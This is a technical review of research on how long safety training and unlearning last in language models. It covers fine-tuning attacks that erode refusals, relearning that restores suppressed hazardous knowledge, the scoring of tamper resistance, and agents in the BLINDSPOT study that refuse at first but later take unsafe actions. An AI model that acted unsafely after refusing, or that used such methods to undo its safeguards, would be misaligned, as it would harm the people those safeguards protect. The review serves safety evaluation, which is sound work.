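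Existing trajectories don't consistently fit either theory. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless data, most of the loss of safety came within ten steps, which looks more like elasticity. The late collapse that Wang and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B looks more like the fourth-power law. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the weights moved steadily along a "danger" direction, found by training the model on harmful answers, but hardly at all along a "safety" direction, found by giving it more safety training. Fine-tuning apparently didn't just reverse the safety training, as a simple spring analogy might suggest. But the safety direction came from additional training on a finished model, so it may differ from the direction of Qwen's original safety training.

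Closely spaced early checkpoints would be most useful for testing the fourth-power law. On a log-log plot of the loss against training time, the law predicts a slope of 4, direct overlap with the sensitive directions predicts 2, and an elastic return predicts about 1 at first. Researchers should measure the probability of safe reference answers as well as the attack success rate, because the law is about probabilities and a yes-or-no judge could make a gradual change look sudden. They would also need a constant learning rate, because a warm-up makes any decline look slow at the start.

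Comparing declines from the same level, as in Loftus's method, would test whether the rate of decline depends only on a model's distance from its pre-trained state. If it does, a strongly trained model that has weakened to a given level should then decline at the same rate as a weakly trained model that starts there. Under Huang's equation, their rates could differ, because their safe answers may differ in narrowness or in how closely they resemble the later data.

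The most direct test of whether a strong start causes a fast decline would vary the amount and diversity of safety data independently, with an untreated control and several seeds for each combination. If more data of the same diversity shortened the half-life of the effect, developers would face a trade-off between strength and persistence. If only narrower data shortened it, they could strengthen an intervention without making its effect fade faster, as long as they kept the safe answers varied.

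## How unlearned knowledge returns

In experiments by Huang and colleagues, safety training left a trace in the weights even after the model's behaviour had returned to its original level. Similarly, after unlearning, a model may do no better than guessing on the forget set while its weights still contain most of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

### Removal, suppression and damage

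A low score right after unlearning has three possible causes. The method may have removed the knowledge, or it may have suppressed it, so that the knowledge is still in the weights but the model doesn't use it when answering. It may also have damaged the model so badly that it can't answer questions on any subject, as gradient ascent did to Llama-3.1-8B. All three can produce a score of about 25% on WMDP.

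A test of general knowledge shows whether unlearning damaged the model's other knowledge. To tell whether the target knowledge was removed or only suppressed, researchers can train the model further on data that could not teach it the forgotten material. If the knowledge returns, it must have remained in the weights. Removal and suppression can therefore have the same initial effect and differ only in persistence.

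Unlearning also has a reference point that refusal training lacks, a control model that was never trained on the knowledge. This never-trained control shows what complete removal would look like and how much the later training teaches a model that has nothing to recover. The untreated control shows what a complete return of the knowledge would look like. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, defines true forgetting as matching a never-trained model in both answers and internal representations, and calls this an open challenge for large language models.

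### Image classifiers with a never-trained control

Training a large language model from scratch as a control is usually too expensive. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, used small image classifiers instead. Their main model, ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, and then tried to make it forget 500 pictures of aeroplanes.

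The experiment uses atypical pictures, which a model tends to misclassify unless it has trained on them. A model can recognise a typical aeroplane without having seen that particular picture, so with typical pictures, a control model that had never trained on them would score nearly 100% and there would be no return of knowledge to measure.

The never-trained control scored just under 50% on the atypical pictures. Several unlearning methods, including SCRUB and Circuit Breakers, brought the original model down to about the same level. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions for the forget set away from its original ones, and Circuit Breakers does the same to its activations. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the retained pictures only. Accuracy on the forget set rose to nearly 100% for these unlearned models but stayed at about 50% for the control.

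The original model recognised essentially all of the forgotten pictures, so the initial effect was about 50 percentage points for both the unlearned models and the control. After the later training, the retained fraction was close to zero for SCRUB and Circuit Breakers and close to 100% for the control. Because the starting scores were about equal, this difference in persistence doesn't depend on the choice of scale. The control also shows that the retained pictures didn't teach the models to recognise the forgotten ones.

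Another common test, the membership-inference attack, would not have revealed the problem. It uses a model's errors to predict whether a picture was in its training data. The version that Siddiqui and colleagues tried was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the control, compared with 50% for guessing.

They also varied the amount of unlearning for two other methods. The first, catastrophic forgetting, continues training on the retained pictures while steadily shrinking the weights. The second, weight distortion, adds random noise to every weight, then repairs the model by training it on the retained pictures. The table assumes that an untreated control would have stayed at 100%.

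| Method | Passes of unlearning | Forget-set accuracy before relearning | Forget-set accuracy after relearning | Initial effect | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting | 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% | 5.5 points | 13% |
| | 30 | 77.8% | 93.6% | 22.2 points | 29% |
| | 50 | 60.0% | 82.2% | 40.0 points | 45% |
| | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 58.2 points | 58% |
| Weight distortion | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 56.5 points | 69% |
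| | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 54.2 points | 76% |

With catastrophic forgetting, more unlearning produced a larger initial effect and a larger retained fraction, so a stronger start did not mean a faster decline. After 100 passes, catastrophic forgetting had lower forget-set accuracy than weight distortion, but after relearning it had higher accuracy. Because of this crossover, its effect declined more on any scale. The initial four-point gap could be noise, but the conclusion would be the same if the two methods had started equal. However, after relearning, the weight distortion model classified only 89.6% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 92.8% for catastrophic forgetting.

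### How far the weights moved

Siddiqui and colleagues found that they could roughly predict which methods would fail by measuring how far unlearning had moved the weights:

distance = ‖θ_unlearned − θ_original‖

Methods that were easy to reverse, including SCRUB and Circuit Breakers, moved the weights only a little, while methods that resisted relearning moved them further.

The researchers also tested models whose weights were a mixture of the two sets:

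θ(m) = (1 − m) · θ_original + m · θ_unlearned

As m rose from 0 to 1, SCRUB's mixtures remained accurate on the retained pictures, which suggests that the original and unlearned models were close variants of each other. Mixtures of the original model and the never-trained control had low accuracy at intermediate values of m. The distance between two models' weights predicted durability better than this drop in accuracy, called a barrier, because one method created a large barrier without moving the weights far, and its effect was less durable.

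Weight distortion and a method that directly rewards distance from the original weights were both partly tests of this idea. Both resisted relearning better than earlier methods. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but both methods also made the models less accurate on ordinary pictures, so some of the resistance may come from damage to the models. The distance-rewarding method became vulnerable to relearning when the researchers applied it with the same settings to ResNet-34, a model with almost twice as many weights.

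Distance between weights can't by itself show that knowledge was removed, because weights can move a long way without changing a model's output, as in the toy example with two weights. It is also unclear how far these results apply to language models. Forgetting 500 particular pictures is a much better-defined task than forgetting a subject that a model has read about in thousands of documents and can partly infer from others. The comparison is also less clean on higher-resolution pictures, where SCRUB and the never-trained control no longer started at the same level. SCRUB rose from 85.7% to 93.4% on the forget set, while the control fell from 67.5% to 63.5%, so the direction of the result was the same.

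### Testing on held-out facts

If researchers retrain an unlearned language model on the same facts they later test, some of the improvement may be new learning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this by splitting the forget set into two groups of independent facts, T and V. They unlearn both, retrain the model on T and test it on V.

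Learning the year of one historical event, for example, gives almost no help in guessing the year of another. If training on T improves the answers about V, the facts about V must still have been in the weights, and the training must have undone a general tendency to withhold or garble such answers.

Their formal definition of removal is that the unlearned weights contain no information about the answer:

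I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, Y for the answer, and I for mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing doesn't help predict the other. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but perfect unlearning should leave the same weights as if it had been founded in 1949. Nobody can calculate this mutual information for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on V after retraining as a practical substitute.

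They mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, training on random wrong answers, and gradient difference (gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on other text). The facts concerned twentieth-century events, school and university subjects, and hazardous knowledge from WMDP. Each test used 628 facts for retraining and 157 others for measuring recovery. The result is a ratio:

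recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining)

The original model serves as an untreated control and goes through the same retraining, because retraining on multiple-choice questions could improve any model's ability to answer in that format.

For knowledge from pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that left the model's other abilities largely intact. Subtracting the recovery rate from 100% doesn't give the fraction of the initial effect that remains, because accuracy includes lucky guesses. For example, if the original model scored 65%, and unlearning lowered the score to 25% before it rose again to 57%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but 20% of the initial effect would remain.

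Two checks support this result. Deeb and Roger first tested whether retraining on T could itself improve accuracy on V, using random birthdays they had invented and a model that had never seen them. After retraining on T, the model's best accuracy on V was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They also built a model that they knew still contained the facts after unlearning. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%, and then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and retraining on T brought accuracy on V back to 83%.

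Deeb and Roger also taught the birthdays to an ordinary model in a short fine-tuning run, then applied the same three methods. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pre-training does. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach a model fictitious facts before unlearning them, may make some methods look more durable than they would be on knowledge from pre-training.

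Failure to recover the facts in V would not prove that they had been removed, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model. Uncovering the facts in T would then not uncover those in V. The test is also hard to apply to skills such as programming, because practice on some tasks also helps with others. Its use has nonetheless spread. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses the test with 80% of the facts in T and reports accuracy on V before and after retraining. Readers need both figures to separate the initial effect from its persistence.

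### Relearning from harmless text

Unlearned knowledge can return even when the later training includes none of the forget set. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on general background text about subjects in WMDP, after making sure it contained no direct answer to any test question. They then asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10.

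The original Zephyr-7B scored 5.92. Three unlearning methods, applied through LoRA, lowered the score to between 1.00 and 1.67, and the background text raised it again to between 5.08 and 5.20. Assuming the original model would have stayed at 5.92, only 15–17% of each initial effect survived. Gradient ascent on all the weights was no more durable, as its score rose from 1.27 to 6.2.

Background text might help a model work out some answers for the first time, and there was no control model without the original training to measure this. A simpler experiment by the same researchers largely avoids the problem. They had Llama-2-7B memorise lists of English first names in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony", then used unlearning until the model never produced the pair. Next they fine-tuned it on various texts that didn't contain the pair and counted how often the model produced the pair again.

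| Text used for later training | Tests in which the pair returned |
|---|---|
| English lists that stop at "Anthony" | 100% |
| English women's names | 20% |
| Japanese text that ends with "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| None | 0% |

Training on gibberish brought back a little of what the model had memorised, even though gibberish can't teach a model that "Mark" follows "Anthony". Related text brought back far more. Japanese text that ended with "Anthony" worked no better than gibberish, so the word alone was apparently not enough. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that similar sentence structure drives such recovery. That would fit this result, but the Japanese text also differed from the original lists in other ways.

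The strength of the original memory also mattered. Hu and colleagues varied how many times the pair appeared in the lists and measured its return at three points during the later training.

| Repetitions of the pair | Start | After 7 steps | After 12 steps | After 17 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 8% | 48% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 2% | 17% | 97% |
| 3 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 23% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

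All four models scored 0% at the start. Their scores were still similar after seven steps, but ten steps later they ranged from 0% to 100%.

More unlearning made the knowledge harder to recover, as it did in the image classifiers. Relearning for longer didn't always bring back more of it, and in an experiment with TOFU's fictitious authors, recovery declined after about 40 steps. The measured recovery also depended on the test. A model that had undergone RMU easily regained its ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but Hu and colleagues could not get it to complete sentences about the same subjects.

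### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify forgetting by whether it is catastrophic and whether it is reversible. It is catastrophic if the model loses its other knowledge along with the forget set, and reversible if a limited amount of relearning restores nearly all of the model's accuracy on the forget set. The ideal is forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

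They tested Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, on scientific abstracts and code. The first two rows of the table show the results of 100 rounds of gradient ascent, followed by relearning on the forget set. The last two show the results of WAGLE, a technique that changes only the most influential weights, followed by relearning on other data.

| Unlearning and relearning | Forget set: original, unlearned, relearned | Other knowledge: original, unlearned, relearned |
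|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, low learning rate | 78.9%, 9.1%, 80.0% | 65.5%, 6.2%, 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent, high learning rate | 78.9%, 0.0%, 2.1% | 65.5%, 0.0%, 1.8% |
| WAGLE, relearning on half the retained data | 78.9%, 37.8%, 46.9% | 65.5%, 55.9%, 58.3% |
| WAGLE, relearning on unrelated data | 78.9%, 27.8%, 31.5% | 65.5%, 51.4%, 53.5% |

Both gradient-ascent models appeared badly damaged after unlearning, but one recovered completely and the other hardly at all. The first model was retrained only on the forget set, yet its accuracy on other material also rose from 6.2% to 65.0%. The forget set could not have taught it all of that other material, so most of that knowledge must have been suppressed rather than destroyed. Its recovery on the forget set is weaker evidence of suppression, because it could have relearned those texts during retraining.

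The model that didn't recover retained about 97% of its initial effect, but only because it had lost nearly all its abilities. WAGLE came closest to the ideal, retaining 78% of its initial effect in one case and 93% in the other, with moderate losses of other abilities. Xu and colleagues call this forgetting only seemingly irreversible because they had restricted the relearning data. In their main experiments with other methods, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. The two WAGLE models also had different learning rates during unlearning, so the gap between 78% and 93% doesn't show which relearning data are more effective.

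Xu and colleagues looked for a sign inside the model that unlearned knowledge would return. They measured how far the model's average activations had shifted along the original model's two main directions of variation, then averaged this over the layers. On the forget set, the shift was 11.5 for the gradient-ascent model that recovered and 133.2 for the one that didn't, so it would have predicted the outcome before any relearning. But the first WAGLE model had a shift of 11.8 and recovered only slightly. They limit their claim to comparisons with a fixed amount and source of relearning data, and the WAGLE result shows why that limit is necessary.

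### A secret that a probe could still read

Another way to look for hidden knowledge is to train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to distinguish memorised text from other text. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, used one on a tiny language model with about 810,000 weights that had memorised a secret sentence. After they edited the model, it almost never produced the secret, but the probe still identified it with 100% accuracy. When they trained edited models on the secret, it returned within one to three training steps, depending on which part they had edited.

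The unedited model needed two steps by the same count, so the result is weaker evidence of suppression than it looks. The test also trained the models on the answer, and there was no count for a model that had never memorised the secret, so it can't distinguish recovery from very fast learning.

By contrast, when the researchers trained the edited model on background text that didn't contain the secret, its probability of producing the secret stayed below 0.26% for all 50 steps. A model with random weights stayed below 1.6%. The edit was durable by the standard that exposed suppression in the other experiments, but the researchers tried only one kind of background text and a short run.

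The probe's perfect score is also less informative than it seems, because with only one secret a probe can succeed by recognising the particular words. Rupa and Andy ran a better test on a model with nine memorised texts, in which the probe had to classify a text it had not trained on. They taught this model to imitate a control model that had never memorised any fixed text. Afterwards, the probability of the secrets was almost zero in both models, but the probe's best accuracy was 92.2% on the imitator and 66.1% on the control, so the two still differed internally.

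That difference may not reflect knowledge the model can use. In one layer of a larger model, the researchers deleted the direction that the probe was reading. The probe then did much worse at that layer, but the model could still recite the memorised text almost as well as before. A probe can show that a trace of the training remains, but it takes further training to find out whether the model can turn that trace back into answers.

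### Models that never saw the material

Developers can avoid having to remove hazardous knowledge by keeping it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first filtered out documents that might teach hazardous biology. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training. A milder version used a second classifier to restore harmless documents in the final stage.

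The filtered models are close to never-trained controls, though the filter may have missed some relevant text. The researchers compared them with an unfiltered model and with versions of that model treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles the activations on text about the hazardous subject.

The initial effect of filtering depended on the test. When models had to judge complete answers without seeing a list of options, filtering was slightly more effective than circuit breaking, and the filtered models scored no better than guessing. On multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking had the stronger initial effect. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities.

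Later training reversed the multiple-choice ranking. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. Since the text taught the filtered models almost nothing about hazardous biology, the knowledge that returned after circuit breaking must already have been in the weights.

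The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training far better than the others. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* notes that their scores could improve but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Any improvement would be mostly new learning, since these models had little knowledge to recover. By comparison, the revised version of TAR held up consistently for 500 steps.

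Still, 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the models' pre-training data, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps can usually run several thousand more. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power, and point out that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. Their models were also fairly weak, scoring about 50% on WMDP's biology questions even without filtering, and had not been trained as chat assistants. The results may not carry over to much more capable models, which might infer more from the material left after filtering.

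The filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt. They did well on questions when given a passage that contained the answer, so a model with a search tool could look up what it hadn't learned. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the passage supplied.

Filtering training data also doesn't seem to work for harmful tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and these didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. O'Brien's team suspects that models learn precise scientific facts from a small share of documents, which a filter can remove, but don't need such facts to become toxic or comply with harmful requests.

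## Scores that summarise a whole trajectory

A trajectory with six checkpoints is hard to rank against ten others, so researchers often reduce each trajectory to a single score. They don't agree on which score to use. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards survive later training, reports that studies in the field differ in their attacks, their assumptions about the adversary and their metrics. Every summary score loses information, and most mix the initial effect with its persistence.

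### Safety multiplied by capability

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, fine-tuned eleven models on biology data for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. They wanted a score that would distinguish a model that stays safe for 400 steps from one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. Their tamper resistance integral (TRI) is

TRI = (1/T) · ∫ S(t) · C(t) dt

where the integral runs from step 0 to step T = 500. S(t) is safety, the share of WMDP biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong, and C(t) is capability, its average accuracy on three general tests. The paper's own formula has no division by T, but the published scores are all below 1, so they must be averages.

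TRI multiplies safety by capability at each checkpoint, then averages the products. Suppose a model is perfectly safe but useless for the first half of the run, then fully capable but unsafe for the second half. Its average safety and average capability are both 0.5, which multiply to 0.25, but its TRI is zero because it was never safe and useful at the same time.

| Model | Added safeguard | TRI |
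|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | None | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B | Representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | None | 0.277 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.212 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | None | 0.194 |
| Llama 3 8B | TAR | 0.145 |

The most useful result is for TAR, which ranked last on the TRI. Its developers had claimed that it could survive long fine-tuning, and its average safety of 0.917 would look excellent in a study that measured only safety, but its average capability was 0.144. (The paper gives TAR's TRI score as 0.145 in its table and 0.161 in its text, but TAR comes last either way.) A safety of 0.917 means that the model got only about 8% of the biosecurity questions right, when guessing would get 25%, so it probably often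 failed to pick any of the options. A model that guessed every answer would have a safety of 0.75 and a capability of roughly 0.25, for a TRI of about 0.19.

A model can also get a higher TRI because it knows less. A model with the same accuracy a on hazardous and general questions would score a(1 − a), which is highest when a is 50% and falls as accuracy rises further. A similar effect may explain why the 1.7B Qwen model scored higher than both the smaller and the larger one. Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that tamper resistance is apparently unrelated to model size, but the Qwen models could have ranked in this order even if the later training had changed nothing.

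Nor does the TRI separate the start from the decline. If capability stays constant at c,

TRI = c × (S(0) − average loss of safety)

Suppose two models each have a capability of 0.6. One has a constant safety of 0.5, while the other's safety falls in a straight line from 0.7 to 0.3. The second starts 0.2 higher but averages 0.2 below its starting value, so both score 0.30. A third model whose safety rose from 0.3 to 0.7 would score the same. Dahlgren and Muhamed print each model's curves, which readers need to tell such cases apart.

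The small differences in the table mean little. Latent adversarial training, for example, disturbs a model's activations during safety training. The model defended this way scored 0.005 higher than Llama 3.1 8B, which the paper treats as the undefended baseline. But the defended model is a version of Llama 3, not Llama 3.1, so the baseline isn't a proper untreated control. The difference is also smaller than the 0.022 change in Llama 3.1's own score when the researchers halved the batch size.

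Each benchmark has only 100 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. If capability is 0.6, a 5-point error in safety would change the TRI by 0.03. Testing six checkpoints doesn't average this error away, because the questions are the same each time. Even so, the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be noise.

### Area under a recovery curve

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, use a score that removes the starting level. They made a Llama model with three billion weights unlearn some of TOFU's fictitious authors, then trained it on a tenth of the forget set for 64 steps. At each checkpoint they measured p_t, the probability that the model gave to the forgotten answers, and rescaled it by the room it had to recover:

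y_t = (p_t − p_0) / (p_orig − p_0)

Here p_0 is the probability just after unlearning and p_orig is the original model's. If an untreated control would have stayed at p_orig, y_t is one minus the retained fraction. The recovery area, for which lower values are better, is the average height of the y_t curve, so it is roughly the average share of the initial effect that was missing during relearning.

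The researchers used the score to test CLReg, which pushes a model's internal representations of the forget set away from those of other material. They added it to SimNPO, an existing unlearning method, and repeated the experiment with three seeds.

| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.310 | 0.352 | 0.324 | 0.329 |
| SimNPO with CLReg | 0.241 | 0.218 | 0.224 | 0.228 |
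| Difference | −0.069 | −0.134 | −0.100 | −0.101 |

CLReg therefore raised the average retained fraction from about 67% to 77%. With only three seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is wide, from about 2 to 18 percentage points. CLReg also made the model's answers about the forgotten authors less coherent, but this probably doesn't explain the improvement, because a weaker setting that kept the answers coherent had an even lower recovery area (0.212, from one seed).

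Because the score removes the initial effect, it can't show which method leaves the most effect in place. Without CLReg, NPO had by far the lowest recovery area, at 0.068, compared with 0.383 for gradient difference. But NPO had also suppressed the least. In the paper's main experiments, the model still gave the forgotten answers a probability of 0.36 after NPO, compared with 0.12 after SimNPO and 0.03 after gradient difference. Assuming that the original probability was close to 1, we can multiply each initial effect by the average retained fraction:

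| Method | Initial effect | Average retained fraction | Average remaining effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.64 | 93% | 0.60 |
| SimNPO | 0.88 | 67% | 0.59 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 62% | 0.60 |

The starting probabilities come from separate training runs, so the calculation is rough. It suggests that the three methods suppressed the answers about equally well over the 64 steps, although their recovery areas differ by a factor of more than five.

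The score becomes unstable as the initial effect approaches zero. Suppose the original probability is 0.90 and unlearning lowers it to 0.10. An error of 0.02 in a later measurement then changes y_t by 0.025. If unlearning lowers the probability only to 0.85, the same error changes y_t by 0.40. The score is undefined if unlearning leaves the probability unchanged.

A simple difference avoids dividing by a small number. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) defines recovery as accuracy after the attack minus accuracy after unlearning. It also reports the change on matched material that the model should have kept, to reveal general damage. But recovery can be low because unlearning had little effect in the first place. In Ataee and Triantafillou's experiments, models that unlearning had left unchanged recovered almost nothing.

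*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* controls for initial effect by matching checkpoints. The researchers saved a checkpoint after every epoch of unlearning, retrained each one, and compared checkpoints from two methods when their forget-set accuracy before retraining was nearly the same. Their proposed method kept its advantage. Because they matched on measured accuracy, some regression to the mean is possible.

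### How the spacing of checkpoints changes an area

The usual formula for an area, given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), multiplies the average height of each interval by its length:

area = Σ ½(m_k + m_{k+1}) · (t_{k+1} − t_k)

where m_k is the score at step t_k. Tang and Khanna measured recovery at steps 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, but gave each of the seven intervals equal weight. The single step from 0 to 1 therefore counts as much as the 32 steps from 32 to 64, and the first eight steps, an eighth of the training, make up four-sevenths of the score.

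This can reverse a ranking. In the table, none of model P's knowledge returns until step 16, but all of it has returned by step 32. In model Q, 40% returns in the first step and no more after that.

| | Recovery area, equal intervals | Recovery area, weighted by steps |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Model Q | 0.37 | 0.40 |

P looks more durable when all intervals are weighted equally, but Q does when they are weighted by length. Equal weighting makes sense if the main worry is knowledge that returns after a few steps, but it is a poor guide to what happens to a model during long fine-tuning.

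*Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports an unlearned model's highest score during retraining, rather than its average. The score is measured on forgotten material that is not in the retraining data. A peak is appropriate when an adversary can stop at the best checkpoint. But it still depends partly on the score before retraining, and it tends to rise with the number of checkpoints because each extra noisy measurement is another chance of a high score.

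### Steps to a threshold

Another approach is to count how much later training a model can take before it crosses some level. In early work on unlearning, this was the relearn time, which *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, defines as the number of epochs an unlearned model needs to regain its original accuracy on the forget set. A short time suggests that information remained in the weights. But some material is easy to learn from scratch, so a later measure, the Anamnesis Index, divides by the time a never-trained control needs:

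AIN = r(unlearned model) / r(never-trained control)

where r is the number of steps needed to come within a chosen percentage of the original accuracy. The ideal value is 1. *CovarNav* (2023) points out that a value far above 1 may also be a bad sign, because it suggests that unlearning changed the weights so much that an observer could tell it had taken place.

For harmful behaviour, *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) sets a threshold of acceptable harmfulness. A model has strong resistance if no amount of harmful training takes it past the threshold, and weak resistance if crossing it takes more training steps than the adversary can run. According to the paper, this assumes that the model performs poorly on harmful tasks to begin with.

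The starting level matters even for models that begin well below the threshold. If an effect decays exponentially with half-life h, and E* is the effect that remains at the threshold, the crossing time is

t* = h × log₂(E(0)/E*)

Doubling the initial effect adds one half-life to the crossing time, so a model can last longer because it started stronger, because it declined more slowly, or both. For interventions A and B from the earlier example, the choice of threshold also determines which one wins:

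| Threshold (attack success rate) | Steps for A to cross | Steps for B to cross |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 58 | 0 (starts above it) |
| 42% | 85 | 37 |
| 45% | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 134 | 241 |

A half-life is the time an intervention takes to lose half of its own initial effect. With exponential decay, it doesn't depend on the starting level, so it separates persistence from the initial effect completely. With other decay shapes, it describes only the first half of the loss. If A's loss grew in proportion to t⁴ and its effect still passed through 15 points at step 100, its half-life would be 92 steps instead of 58. A would look more durable, but its effect would disappear completely soon afterwards.

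### Runs that never cross

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, used a threshold to compare about a dozen safeguards. They trained each model on WMDP biosecurity questions for up to 510 steps, stopping early if it answered more than 60% of a separate set correctly or if its perplexity on ordinary text doubled, a sign that training had broken it. The table shows some of their results for the lowest of five learning rates, averaged over three seeds.

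| Intervention | Accuracy at the start | Reported steps | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 | 60.7% |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 60.7% |
| RMU | 25.9% | 510 | 55.8% |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | 510 | 44.4% |
| TAR | 29.0% | 510 | 30.7% |

The untreated model started 12 points below the threshold. The model treated with ELM, an unlearning method, started 40 points below it but took only 27 steps longer to cross it, so ELM's large initial effect must have faded quickly. The last three interventions have the same score because none of their runs crossed the threshold, although RMU had almost reached it and TAR had hardly moved.

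An average can also hide runs that didn't cross. At the next learning rate, the paper reports a mean of 223 steps for gradient difference, with a standard deviation of 248 and a mean final accuracy of 57.4%. These figures fit two runs that crossed at step 80 and a third that reached the 510-step limit without crossing, which would put every run far from the mean.

Counting a broken model as an endpoint creates a different ambiguity. At the highest learning rate, the untreated model and a model protected by SpecDef both score 10 steps. SpecDef, the researchers' own method, rescales some of the weights so that training fails. After 10 steps, the untreated model's accuracy was 60.9% and the SpecDef model's was 19.5%, so the same score can mean either a complete failure to resist training or a successful defence.

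Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that different starting accuracies could distort the comparison, but reply that every earlier method eventually reached the threshold. This supports their main conclusion, that none of these methods prevents relearning when learning rates vary, but it doesn't justify ranking the methods by the number of steps they took. Starting accuracies can sometimes make a ranking more convincing. At the highest learning rate, a model from *Deep Ignorance*, with hazardous biology filtered out of its training data, began at 40.8% and took 126 steps to cross the threshold, while the TAR model began further from it, at 29.0%, and took 66. The filtered model's advantage can't come from its starting accuracy, but it is also a different and weaker model, which may learn more slowly.

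Statisticians call a run that ends before the event of interest right-censored. Its crossing time is unknown but must be later than the last observation. Suppose three of five runs cross at steps 80, 120 and 200, and the other two haven't crossed by step 500. Leaving out those two gives a mean of 133 steps, which understates the intervention's durability because the most durable runs are missing. Entering 500 for both gives a mean of 280, which is still below the true mean crossing time.

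The Kaplan–Meier method, common in medical research, instead estimates the share of runs that are still below the threshold after t steps:

K(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all crossings up to step t

where d is the number of runs that cross at a given step and n is the number still under observation and below the threshold just before it. In the example, the share falls to 80%, 60% and then 40%. The median crossing time is 200 steps, however long the last two runs would have lasted. If a computer fault had ended one of them at step 150, it would count in n until then and drop out afterwards.

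The area under this curve up to a fixed limit is the restricted mean. Here it is 280 steps, the same as before, but this figure can now be accurately described as the average number of steps below the threshold during the first 500. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) uses the restricted mean to handle runs that never reach a target. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it for agents that never take a certain action, and also estimates the hazard, which is the probability that an agent takes the action at each step given that it has not done so yet.

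These methods handle missing crossing times correctly, but their results still depend on the starting level. To remove this dependence, researchers could compare runs that begin at the same level or base each run's threshold on its initial effect.

### Failure after an initial refusal

Refusals can also break down within a conversation, without any training. Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, tested 13 models as agents that could use tools in simulated workplaces. A simulated user tried to get the agent to break a policy, often changing its approach after a refusal, and conversations lasted 14.7 turns on average. The model's weights stay the same throughout, so turns take the place of training steps. Among the scores is the post-refusal failure rate:

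PFR = (conversations with a refusal followed by an unsafe action) / (conversations with an initial refusal)

Multiplying the PFR by the initial refusal rate gives the share of all adversarial conversations in which the model refused at first and failed later.

| Model | Refused at first | PFR | Refused, then failed | Refused and did not fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 34% | 17% | 33% |
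| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36% | 47% | 17% | 19% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 20% | 60% | 12% | 8% |

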